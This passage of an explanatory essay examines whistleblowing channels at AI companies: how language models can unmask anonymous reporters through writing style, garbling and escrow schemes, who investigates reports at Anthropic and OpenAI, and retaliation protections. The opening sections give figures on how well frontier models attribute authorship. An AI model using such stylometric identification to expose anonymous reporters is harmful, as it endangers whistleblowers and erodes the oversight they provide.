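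Some models can name a text's author without a list of candidates. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Reddit comments, and it named the right author about 30% of the time. On stories, its accuracy rose from 13.8% for those under 500 words to 43.3% for those over 4,000. In five runs on each Reddit comment, the model gave the same name every time for 32.6% of comments and the right name every time for 25%. A name that came up in all five runs was correct about three times in four, so anyone with access to the model could learn which of its guesses to trust.

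The model did far better with familiar authors. This poses little risk to most office workers, but many AI researchers publish papers and blog posts under their own names. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models choosing among experts in closely related fields identified the author of an anonymized scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. So if a manager can't recognize someone's style, that is weak evidence that a model couldn't either.

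The risk that a language model will identify a reporter from the text of a report is much smaller when the model has no samples of the candidates' writing and doesn't already know their work. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three open models that were given only the candidates' names. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8.0% with fifteen, compared with 33.3% and 6.7% for random guessing.

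None of these experiments used real hotline reports. But style evidence can help a manager identify the engineer even if it isn't conclusive by itself. If the meeting has already reduced the suspects to two, and their writing styles make one three times as likely as the other to have written the text, the manager's confidence in that suspect rises from 50% to 75%. OpenAI promises to respect a request for anonymity, but its policy does not expressly forbid managers from comparing writing styles.

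Rewriting the report helps disguise the writer's style. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that works out which features of a text point to its author, then uses that reasoning to guide a rewrite. It made news articles harder to trace to their authors while preserving the meaning. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) instead moved each student's text toward the average style of a group of similar writers. This reduced the risk most against the strongest of the three attack methods tested. An engineer who tries this with a chatbot should use a personal account, since a work account may keep a copy of the draft.

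Rewording a report without changing its meaning leaves in facts that can identify the writer, such as their presence at a particular meeting. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) argue in *A False Sense of Privacy* that removing explicit identifiers gives false reassurance because subtler content can still identify people. Of the protections they tested, differential privacy (adding controlled randomness) did reduce this risk, but it also made the text much less useful. If an engineer removed every revealing fact from a report, it would likewise be less useful to an investigator.

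### Leaving out the technical details

In its noncompliance policy, Anthropic tells reporters to leave out sensitive code and protected technical details. This is sensible because the report sits on an outside vendor's server, and the details of a biological-weapons test or a security system could be dangerous if they leaked. The rule may also protect the reporter, since code that only a few people work with can narrow down who wrote the report.

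For some reports, though, the code is the evidence. Suppose the team ran the test, but someone changed a setting so that the model made only one attempt at each task instead of the planned hundred. The easiest way to prove this is to attach the configuration file. Under Anthropic's rule, the engineer would have to write something like "the number of attempts was lower than planned" and hope the recipient could find the right file. If the recipient asks a member of the test team for help, the question may alert the person who changed the setting.

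The engineer could instead describe where to look, for instance by naming the model and the test and giving the date of the run, if none of these is protected. A company could also give investigators a secure place on its own systems to receive files, but reporters would probably have to log in to use it. A company would therefore struggle to offer anonymity, secrecy and full technical evidence together. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is "too vague", so reporters at both companies have to judge how much detail is enough.

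### Garbled reports

Economists have proposed that a company protect reporters by deliberately making its records unreliable, so that a recorded complaint no longer proves that anyone complained. This protection does not depend on hiding who the reporters are.

Even when software keeps a report anonymous, the organization's response can reveal who made it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with three parties: a principal such as a head office, an agent such as a manager who may be misbehaving, and a monitor such as an employee who sees what the manager does. The manager can credibly threaten to retaliate if head office intervenes. If head office intervenes only when the employee reports, any intervention reveals that the employee reported. The threat then keeps the employee silent, so head office stops receiving reports if its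 interventions follow them too closely.

The remedy is to intervene sometimes without a report. Suppose an employee reports with probability *p*, and the company records a non-report as a report with probability *g*. It always records real reports correctly. The chance that a recorded report is real is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, the probability that a recorded complaint is real is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. A manager who sees the record, or sees the company act on it, should conclude that the employee probably did not complain. Without garbling, the probability would be 100%. The protection weakens as real reports become more common, and if half of employees report, the probability rises to 83% with the same *g*.

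Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, model the employee's decision. In slightly simplified notation, someone with something to report will do so if

*B* + (1 − *g*)(*S* − *qK*) ≥ 0.

Here *B* is the personal satisfaction of speaking up, *S* is the good that the employee expects the report to do, *q* is the chance that the record leaks, and *K* is the harm to the employee if it does. Garbling lowers *K*, because a leaked record is less convincing. It also makes silence less safe, since the company may record a complaint even if the employee says nothing. In this model, a "leak" can be a breach of security or just the company acting on the report, for example by sending the manager for training. A company can't avoid the second kind if it wants reports to have any effect.

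The company can still learn the overall rate of complaints by subtracting *g* from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − *g*. If 28% of records show a complaint and *g* is 20%, the true rate is about 0.08 / 0.8, or 10%.

#### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling with one of Bangladesh's largest clothing manufacturers. Interviewers telephoned workers from two plants outside working hours and asked whether their direct supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. In the garbled version, the interviewer explained that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". They also tested whether it helped to chat with workers first to build trust, or not to ask which team they were on or who supervised them. They randomly assigned each worker to one of nine combinations of these methods.

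J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary by a research network that runs randomized trials, gives results for 2,245 workers:

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behavior | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.53% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.78% | 4.8 percentage points |

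In relative terms, Boudreau and colleagues put the increases at 45%, 290% and 271%. Building trust and removing team details had no clear effect across the three types of harassment, although the 2022 draft had found that removing team details increased some kinds of reports. The lack of a clear effect suggests that workers cared more about being able to deny a complaint, which is a bad sign for channels that rely only on collecting less information about the reporter.

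The researchers did not independently check the accounts and assumed that workers would not invent harassment. That assumption is plausible here. They cite a separate survey of garment workers in which 20% had witnessed physical harassment but only 1% said it had happened to them, which suggests that workers greatly underreport harassment they have experienced when asked directly.

#### Garbling for AI safety

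An AI company could run a similar survey. Suppose it asks 400 technical staff every quarter whether they have seen anyone skip a required safety test or withhold a result, and ten answer yes. If a computer independently changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% chance, the survey would record 88 yes answers on average, from which the company would correctly estimate that ten were real. But the standard error of that estimate is also about ten, so the company could not tell ten real complaints from none.

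Boudreau and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the number of changes in advance. If the computer marks exactly 80 of the 400 questionnaires to record "yes" whatever the answer, the standard error falls to about 1.6 complaints. Fixing the number within small groups gives more precise results for each group but weaker protection. For example, if the computer marks two questionnaires in a team of eight and the record then shows three complaints, at least one must be real.

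Garbling suits this kind of repeated yes-or-no question, where management wants to know whether a problem is widespread, but not the engineer's report. A computer can turn a "no" into a "yes", but it can't usefully invent an account of a missing test, because the recipient would look in the folder and find the test. The company also couldn't learn from the survey which test to run before next week's release.

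For individual reports, a company could garble its response by auditing some releases at random. An earlier working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), suggests first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without changing how much it reveals about whether someone reported. Suppose staff report a problem with one release in ten. The company might begin by auditing 10% of reported releases and 2% of the others, and later raise these rates to 50% and 10%. In both periods, an audited manager should think there is about a 36% chance that someone reported.

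However, ignoring half of all reports about biological-weapons tests would be reckless. To follow up every report and protect the engineer equally well, the company would have to audit a fifth of the releases nobody had reported. A developer that releases only a few major models a year could audit them all, so that an audit would not reveal whether anyone had complained. The auditors would need to check the same list of tests each time, because going straight to the missing test would expose the engineer who reported it.

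### Escrows

An escrow is designed for people who would speak up if they knew they weren't alone. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) propose that a trusted intermediary hold an allegation and forward it only when a set number of others have made a matching one. Their main example is sexual harassment, where the first accuser bears most of the risk and others often follow. Accusers don't know whether their allegation is the first or the one that triggers release, so if the details match, investigators have less reason to suspect that one accuser copied another.

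The disadvantage is that some allegations never leave the escrow. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let people withdraw and complain directly at any time. They expect escrows to work best when people currently underreport true allegations and when more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

An escrow's value depends on how much more willing it makes people to report. Suppose three engineers independently notice the missing test, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it directly. The company then has about a 27% chance of receiving at least one report. If an escrow that needs two matching reports raises each engineer's willingness to 40%, the company's chance of hearing about the problem rises to about 35%. But if each engineer was already 40% likely to report directly and the escrow didn't change that, it would reduce the company's chance from 78% to 35%. If only one engineer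 knows, the company never hears through the escrow.

In their 2022 draft, Boudreau and colleagues estimated from Bangladeshi data that among teams with at least one victim of any type of harassment, 57% had at least two. For physical harassment alone, the chance of a second victim reporting was 13.5%. An escrow that matched complaints by team and type would therefore have missed most of the physical harassment.

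At an AI company, an escrow would suit a pattern that several people see over time, such as an executive who repeatedly presses evaluators on different teams to soften their conclusions. Each evaluator may doubt that their experience proves much, and the intermediary can easily match reports by the executive's name. An escrow would work poorly for the missing test, because access restrictions may mean that only one or two people know about it, and two engineers might describe the same omission so differently that the intermediary fails to match their reports. Waiting for a match is also dangerous when the model ships in a week. A sensible design would let the reporter set a date, such as the day before release, on which the report goes forward even without a match.

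Escrows are also hard to combine with anonymous web forms. If the intermediary doesn't know who the reporters are, one person could file twice and trigger the release. The intermediary therefore needs to verify that the reports come from different people, so reporters have to trust it with at least part of their identity.

### Whether anonymous reports are harder to investigate

Anonymity makes an investigator's job harder. When reporters give their names, investigators usually move to email or phone calls, according to JD Supra. An anonymous reporter may take days to answer a question or never log in to the reporting system again. The investigator also can't easily judge whether the person was in a position to know, or ask a follow-up question as soon as it comes to mind. Companies' substantiation rates for anonymous and named reports are only a rough guide to this effect, because people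 may choose anonymity for different kinds of allegations.

The objection is strongest if the person would otherwise have given a name. Even an anonymous report with little detail is an improvement if they would otherwise have said nothing. Companies can get some evidence of which case is more common by tracking the share of reporters who stay anonymous, which AIWI recommends as an indicator of trust. A high share may mean that staff fear retaliation, in which case discouraging anonymous reports would mostly lose information. Confidential reporting is better for people who trust the recipient. One way to encourage it, used in aviation programs, is to remove the reporter's name after staff have had a chance to ask questions.

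How hard it is to protect a reporter's identity depends on the allegation. An investigator can confirm that a test is missing by comparing the framework's list with the files, and hardly needs to know who noticed. The reporter can help by citing only records that many colleagues could have seen. Protecting the reporter is much harder if the allegation is that a manager told testers in a private conversation to stop early, because the investigator has to ask the people who were there, and even the first question may reveal that one of them has talked.

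## Who receives and investigates reports

The outcome of the engineer's report about the missing test depends largely on who opens it. That person decides whom to question and whether anyone who could delay the release hears about the problem in time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures, and under them the two companies would handle the same report quite differently.

### The path at Anthropic

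Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026. Under the revised noncompliance policy, the report goes first to the Integrity and Compliance team, then to the RSO or another senior leader the engineer names. Anthropic's job advertisement *Head of Integrity & Compliance* describes Integrity as a new organization that combines the company's compliance and risk management work outside security. Its staff probably didn't run the biological-weapons tests, which helps their independence. But they may need an expert to tell them whether a test is missing or a colleague filed the results under another name.

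Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to investigate reports promptly, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who investigates. An investigation into a missing test could be short. After confirming the gap, the investigator would ask whoever approved the release about it. If that person produces results from an outside tester, the matter could end the same day. If nobody can, the Responsible Scaling Officer is well placed to act, because the officer's job includes approving decisions to develop or deploy a model.

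The board hears about every report in its quarterly updates, but the company tells it promptly only after determining that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. This rule is hard to apply when the report is about a test that wasn't run, because nobody knows how large the risk is without the result. A recipient might think the new model is only slightly more capable than the last one, and so leave the omission for the next update.

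Anthropic's review of its first year under the RSP gives an example of such a judgment. Besides the late evaluations, Anthropic found that some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It also had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. It concluded that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk, which may well have been true of the models of 2024. But if the company judged today that a skipped test posed minimal risk, the directors might not hear about it for almost three months.

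The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the RSP, has gained powers since April 2026. Anthropic now briefs it regularly on evaluations and safeguards, and must arrange an external review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one. But under the clause on noncompliance, the Trust has no role in receiving reports, and only the board is promised the quarterly updates. About once a year, a third party also reviews whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. That reviewer might find the missing test without a report from staff, but probably long after the release.

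### The path at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Compliance team receives and tracks reports. If it treats a report as an AI safety concern, it reviews it with "relevant subject matter experts", who AIWI notes could be internal or external. This is the review described earlier, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. Compliance can then close the report or escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

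OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of the company's safety leaders. The *Preparedness Framework* makes the group responsible for overseeing the framework and recommending safeguards. Its recommendations range from approving a deployment to requesting further evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The group could therefore recommend that someone run the test, as the engineer wants, but it could not order a delay by itself.

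According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. An engineer's report is most useful if it reaches this committee before the release, but Compliance controls whether it does. AIWI found no direct route for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome.

If Compliance treats the missing test as possible misconduct, the procedure is more formal. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. After discussing the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as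 those in HR, the investigator reports them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.

| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No deadline |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before assignment | None mentioned |
| Inquiry | Documents and interviews | Review with subject experts |
| Update to the reporter | Within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
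| News of the outcome | As transparent as privacy and the law allow | Notice that the review has ended |
| Later contact | Possibly 30–45 days after closing, for complaints such as retaliation or harassment | None promised |

OpenAI's deadlines are new. In late 2025, the company told the Future of Life Institute, which surveyed AI companies about their whistleblowing systems, that its policy had no specific timelines. AIWI rightly counted the change as a major improvement but did not note that the deadlines apply only to the misconduct procedure. SB 53 would still require monthly updates on a safety concern covered by the statute.

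Like those monthly updates, OpenAI's 30-day update could arrive well after the model ships. Neither procedure has a faster track for reports about an upcoming release, so the engineer should put the release date in the report's first line.

The misconduct procedure is more thorough, but it might also fail to bring the engineer's report to the board committee that can delay the release. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct, whereas it may escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, which has that power. The policy doesn't prevent Compliance from using both procedures at once, so one team could investigate who skipped the test while the Safety and Security Committee decides whether to delay the release.

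### Comparing the possible recipients

A good recipient of a report is independent of the conduct it describes, knows enough to judge it, and can act on it. At an AI company, these qualities often conflict. The people who understand a biological-weapons evaluation well enough to judge whether it was necessary usually helped design it, run it or approve the release. Someone outside that group may be more impartial but easier to mislead with a technical excuse.

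| Recipient | Independence from the conduct | Technical knowledge | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework officer, such as the RSO | Low if the officer approved the release | High | High |
| Compliance team | Depends on who controls its budget and leadership | Low without expert help | Can investigate and escalate |
| Legal department | Usually outside the test team, but acts for the company | Strong on law, weaker on evaluations | Can advise against a release |
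| Human resources | Usually outside the test team, but answers to management | Low | Mostly discipline and workplace remedies |
| Board committee | Higher if its members are not executives | Varies | High |
| Ombudsperson | High if outside the management line | Varies | Mostly persuasion |
| Outside body | High if it doesn't depend on the company for income | Can be high | Low unless the company grants it powers |

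An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns in confidence and helps people resolve them. One could help the engineer decide whether to file a report and could warn a director privately. But an ombudsperson with no authority over releases can't make anyone run the test. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, no company listed an ombudsperson as a recipient of reports. OpenAI listed a board member or committee, its chief compliance or risk officer, legal and HR departments, an outside third party, and public authorities. xAI listed only managers, legal, HR, and the authorities, so every internal recipient was part of management or worked for it.

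Four companies (OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) told the institute that their whistleblowing function could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. They chose this answer from a prepared list, and it was the most favorable option. If it is accurate, it would solve much of the problem, because a compliance officer could pay an independent biologist to judge whether the missing test mattered. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's later policy how independent the company's Compliance team is from Legal, HR and the executives. Outsiders would learn more than they can from the survey answer if they knew who can dismiss the head of compliance and whether the head can speak to directors without an executive in the room.

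Asking an expert inside the company is faster, but it can expose the reporter. OpenAI told the institute that its function could consult internal AI experts while protecting the details of a case. For the missing test, Compliance could ask an evaluator on another project which biological tests the framework requires for a model of this kind. The evaluator wouldn't need to know that anyone had filed a report. This works less well for a complaint that testers barely tried to draw out the model's abilities, because the expert would have to see the test runs and could probably guess which team the complaint concerned.

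When choosing external reviewers for its Risk Reports, Anthropic excludes organizations with a financial interest in the company, as well as individuals who have such an interest or who have a relative, partner or housemate there. Few executives could meet this standard, because technology companies usually pay them partly in shares. Applying it to everyone who receives reports would rule out almost anyone who could act quickly, but it would be a sensible test for an outside body that takes over when the company's leaders have a personal interest in the outcome.

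The best arrangement for the engineer is probably one in which Compliance takes the report, an expert from outside the release team checks the facts, and a board committee can hold the release. Some airlines go further and give reports to a committee of representatives from the company, the union and the regulator.

### When the recipient made the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves releases, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy where it is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the RSO and the chief executive also made the "ultimate determination" of whether a model's safeguards met the required standard. So staff who report that a release went ahead without a required test are often reporting a decision that the RSO approved.

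An honest RSO can still mishandle a report about their own decision. Suppose the RSO decided last week that the biological-weapons test was redundant because a similar model had passed it in the spring. When a report challenges that decision, the same reasoning will probably still seem convincing to the RSO, who is the person least likely to spot the mistake and may close the case in good faith.

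Anthropic recognized this conflict early and promised a way to report without going through the RSO, but for a long time those reports went to one person. According to the employee who described trying the hotline, staff could escalate a report to the board, where it was handled by Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One reader replied that, as an employee, they would want to reach a director other than Daniela or Dario. The Anthropic employee answered that they would email another director and would suggest adding that option.

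AIWI reported that under the noncompliance policy Anthropic published in December 2025, complaints about the RSO, then Jared Kaplan, still went directly to the president. In the version of the RSP then in force, Anthropic had promised a mechanism for escalating such complaints to "one or more members of the Board of Directors". Because the president sat on the board, Anthropic could argue that it had kept this promise. The arrangement gave staff some protection against an RSO who acted alone, but much less against a decision that the company's top executives had made together, since the only named alternative to the RSO was one of them.

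The list of leaders in the February 2026 policy is an improvement because the engineer can avoid anyone who seems to have been involved. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic also promised that at least one recipient of a report about the RSO's conduct will be a board member. A list of senior leaders satisfies that promise only if it includes a board member. The clause doesn't require one from outside the company, so the chief executive would qualify.

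The promise also depends on someone recognizing that the report concerns the RSO. The engineer can see that the results are missing but may not know who agreed to go ahead without them. If the engineer blames "the release team", Anthropic may not treat the report as a complaint about the RSO, so the guarantee of a board member may not apply. The guarantee that one option will be an executive who doesn't report to the RSO prevents the RSO from pressuring a subordinate, but that executive could be the chief executive, who may have approved the same release.

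OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest. According to a company spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group. If that group recommended the release without the test and Compliance then escalates the report to it, the group will be reviewing its own advice. The report could also go to senior leadership, but they made the final decision on the release. The remaining option is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which may also have looked at the release but is at least a step removed from management. OpenAI's misconduct procedure includes a check for conflicts of interest that would help here, but the company does not extend it to safety concerns. AIWI also found no separate procedure for misconduct by senior leaders.

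There is a good argument for keeping the decision-maker involved, because many reports will turn out to be misunderstandings. The RSO may be able to clear one up quickly or, if the engineer is right, order the test immediately. Sending every report to a committee of directors would be slower and might make a forgotten file seem like an accusation of misconduct. But the RSO can explain the decision without also judging the complaint. A company could tell the RSO about the missing test at once and still bar everyone who approved the release from deciding whether the report is substantiated. Compliance could check the release's approval record before choosing an investigator, so that the rule doesn't depend on the reporter knowing who approved the release.

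### Lawyers as recipients

Legal departments often receive reports because a report may reveal that the company has broken the law. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quote, advises insiders to be wary of legal departments for the same reason. A company's lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower", and they have no duty to pass the complaint to the government. They must side with the company if its interests conflict with the engineer's, for instance because a written finding would help the attorney general seek a penalty.

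The other objection concerns attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. When a company lawyer interviews the engineer for that purpose, the client is the company, so the company rather than the engineer decides whether to waive any privilege. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege can cover a company lawyer's interviews with ordinary employees as well as senior executives.

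Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. If a manager told the engineer to skip the test because it would delay the launch, the engineer can still testify to that, and a court can still order the company to produce the test logs. But the company may be able to withhold the lawyer's notes of the interview, or emails in which lawyers and managers discussed the report. Those documents could matter a great deal if the engineer later lost a promotion and had to prove that the manager knew about the report. AIWI objects that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming privilege over such discussions.

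Lawyers do have advantages. Legal privilege can keep the file from hostile litigants, so managers may speak more frankly and investigators may record more damaging findings. Lawyers also know how to preserve evidence. They can tell whether a skipped test broke SB 53 as well as the framework, which at OpenAI could determine whether the report is investigated at all. And a company lawyer's duty is to the company, not its executives. If the lawyer knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial harm, American professional rules generally require the lawyer to take the matter to higher authority, if necessary the board.

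These advantages are a stronger reason to have lawyers advise the investigation than to have them run it. Lawyers' professional duty to go to the board is strongest when the law has clearly been broken, and it does little for an engineer who reports that a lawful test was too easy. Privilege may encourage candor, but it also lets the company keep the record secret from the person who made the report. A company could get most of the benefit by using privileged channels only for legal advice and having Compliance keep an unprivileged record of when the report arrived, who learned of it and what the company did. Investigators should also tell the engineer at the start of an interview whom the lawyer represents.

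AIWI criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy for giving the legal team too much control, and credits the 2026 version with putting Compliance at the center. But Security Legal is still one of the teams that may lead a misconduct investigation.

### Appeals

Neither company's published policy offers an appeal. If Compliance at OpenAI concludes that the right people approved the release knowing the test was missing, the engineer has no right to ask for a second review by someone else. OpenAI tells staff that some safety concerns may not be resolved to their complete satisfaction, because people can disagree in good faith. Good-faith disagreement is a poor reason to refuse a second review when the engineer believes the reviewers read the wrong version of the framework.

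At Anthropic, the engineer could send the same report to another leader on the list. This might work in practice, but that leader has no stated duty to reopen the case or overrule a colleague, so it isn't an appeal. The quarterly updates are another check because they include reports that the company did not substantiate. A director who found the explanation weak could ask for the file, though the engineer would have no way of knowing whether anyone had.

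Some companies have told the Future of Life Institute that they offer more. One respondent reported that staff could escalate internally and to regulators if the company missed its deadlines, although OpenAI and xAI both reported having no timelines. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose an answer indicating that they had a documented procedure for retaliation claims, including appeal rights. The same answer also covered investigators, timelines and standards of evidence, so it is weak evidence for any one of these features. The appeal rights also concerned how the company had treated the reporter, so they would not help the engineer get the test run.

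A company could allow an appeal only if the reviewer had a conflict of interest, overlooked evidence or failed to answer the allegation. An honest disagreement about risk would not be grounds for appeal. The main argument against appeals is that a persistent employee could use them to reopen every technical judgment and hold up releases, and these limits would mostly prevent that. Someone who took no part in the original review would have to hear the appeal, ideally a director from outside management.

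To appeal, a reporter also needs to know the reasons for the decision. Anthropic does not promise in the RSP to share its findings with the reporter, and OpenAI does not promise to explain the result of a safety review. An engineer who receives a one-sentence reply can't tell whether the reviewers found the test, decided it was unnecessary or never looked. A short explanation would be enough to show whether there is anything to appeal, and an anonymous reporter could read it if it were posted on the hotline's platform. It would have to arrive before the release, while the company can still run the test without withdrawing a model people already use.

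## Protection against retaliation

Retaliation is adverse treatment of a person because they raised a concern, helped someone else do so or took part in an investigation. For instance, a company might run a test that an engineer reported missing, but deny the engineer a promotion a few months later because of the report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all say they forbid retaliation.

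*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found retaliation in 57–67% of its cases. The most common forms were harassment (27–37%) and unjust dismissal (20–30%), and 13–23% of the whistleblowers received death threats. Researchers tend to choose dramatic disputes for case studies, so retaliation is probably much less common among people who quietly use a hotline. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in 43–83% of the cases. A similar share (40–83%) involved doubts that anyone would act on the report.

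### What the policies forbid

OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against a person for using their rights under the policy, or any that is "intended to discourage you or others from raising concerns". The second part covers a manager who threatens the whole team before anyone has reported. OpenAI's examples of obvious retaliation are trying to dismiss someone, demoting them, reducing their responsibilities and harassing them. Its subtler examples are a pattern of deliberately isolating someone and singling them out for negative treatment. The policy also protects people who refuse to take part in misconduct, such as an engineer who won't sign a false statement that a test took place.

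Anthropic's February 2026 policy also lists specific prohibited acts, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives both companies full marks for their lists. In its survey for the index, the institute asked companies which of seven forms of retaliation they explicitly prohibit. These included dismissal, exclusion from meetings, industry blacklisting and legal action against the whistleblower. Instead of choosing from the list, OpenAI replied that the law already treats dismissal, demotion, negative performance reviews and pay cuts as possible retaliation, and that its policy covers them all.

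That reply leaves some of the seven forms to the general wording of OpenAI's policy. Leaving the engineer out of every planning meeting would fit the example of isolation, but missing one invitation isn't a pattern. Blacklisting would count as an adverse action, but it usually happens after someone leaves, and OpenAI's policy doesn't mention former employees outside the European Union.

### The good-faith test

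These protections apply to reports made in good faith, which OpenAI defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI safety concern needs more attention. The engineer's report is therefore protected even if it is mistaken, for example because an outside tester ran the test and nobody told the engineer. OpenAI does not protect a report that its author knows to be false or misleading.

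The definition does not clearly cover people who sincerely believe something on poor grounds. Suppose the engineer never opened the results folder and relied on a rumor. The belief is honest but perhaps not reasonable, so it may meet neither OpenAI's test of good faith nor its description of bad faith. The first published version of the policy, from October 2024, protected good-faith reporters "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". The 2026 version omits those words, although it still protects a reasonable belief that proves wrong.

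OpenAI also dropped a rule that prohibited staff from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report through the Integrity Line. In 2024, a manager who searched access logs for the name of an engineer who had sent such a report would have broken that rule. Under the 2026 policy, the engineer would probably have to argue that the search was an adverse action or was meant to discourage reports.

Reporting in good faith doesn't excuse every way of collecting evidence. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes improper system access, mishandling restricted data and taking documents outside its systems, unless the law protects doing so. An engineer who makes a protected report could therefore still be dismissed for copying the results folder to a personal laptop. The engineer and the company may then disagree about whether the report or the copying led to the dismissal. Huo (2026) reports such a dispute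 in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Three former employees say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

### Honest feedback and performance management

OpenAI states that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". Some exclusion of this kind is necessary because otherwise an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a report to make dismissal harder, and managers might be afraid to give a reporter ordinary criticism.

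A manager who wants to punish an engineer for reporting a breach will often do it through performance management and is unlikely to mention the report. The engineer's next review might criticize slow work or poor collaboration, and both criticisms might be partly true. Reporting can even cause the poor performance. If the engineer spends two days on the report and colleagues then become slow to answer questions, the engineer might miss a deadline, which the manager can truthfully cite in the review.

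It is also unclear whether "honest" applies to performance management or only to feedback. It should probably apply to both, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its ban covers negative performance reviews. An investigator then has to ask whether the manager would have written the same review of someone who hadn't reported anything. An engineer whose reviews were strong until the report and weak afterward has a good case, but a recent hire has no earlier reviews to use as evidence.

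### A reporter moved to another project

Suppose that a month after the report, the manager moves the engineer from biological-weapons evaluations to a customer-support product. The engineer's pay and title stay the same, and the manager says the product team needs someone with testing experience.

To complain under OpenAI's policy, the engineer would have to show that the move was adverse. The unchanged salary makes this harder, but OpenAI lists reduced responsibilities as an example of adverse action. A helpful test, from the US Department of Labor's *Why Whistleblowers Matter*, is whether the action could deter a reasonable employee from speaking out. An engineer who joined the company to work on catastrophic risk might well keep quiet to avoid a year of customer support.

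The move would also make it harder for the engineer to report problems in future. They would probably lose access to the folder where they could see that another test was missing. They might no longer count as a covered employee under SB 53, and so lose the right to use the anonymous channel.

The engineer would also have to show that the manager acted because of the report or to discourage others from reporting. The timing is suspicious but proves little at a company that reorganizes often. If 4% of technical staff change projects in a typical month, one reporter in 25 will move within a month by coincidence. A staffing plan that listed the move before the engineer reported would be strong evidence for the manager. If the manager considered nobody else for the job and can't explain why, that would help the engineer. But the company holds most of these records, so the engineer depends on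 an investigator to look for them.

Anonymous reporting makes it harder to prove that a manager retaliated. The manager can say they didn't know who made the report, so the reporter would have to give up anonymity and then show that the manager had guessed. A company could reduce the problem by requiring someone outside the team to approve any transfer, demotion or dismissal of a reporter for a year after the report. If the report was anonymous, the rule would have to cover everyone who could plausibly have made it, because covering only the reporter would identify them to the manager.

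### What a pledge is worth

Most American employees work at will, which means that their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Even if an employer pledges not to retaliate, a court may not enforce the pledge. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) describes an exception for implied contracts, which bars an employer from dismissing someone in violation of a written or spoken statement that amounts to a contract. The engineer could argue that OpenAI's promise to "protect you from Retaliation" is such a statement, but AIWI warned that this argument is weak if the employment contract disclaims any rights arising from company policies.

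The engineer has a better claim if the report alleged a breach of law. According to Asian Journal's *Retaliation for employee complaints of wrongdoing can be costly for employers*, California's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of a statute to someone with authority over them or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. A report to the company's own compliance team can therefore be protected. An employee who wins may recover lost wages, lost benefits and compensation for emotional distress, and the court may award legal fees.

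The report about the missing test could fall under this law, since SB 53 makes a breach of the framework unlawful. Even a strong retaliation claim can take a long time to prove, and the employee may be out of work meanwhile. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging such retaliation.

#### Who investigates, and what the reporter gets

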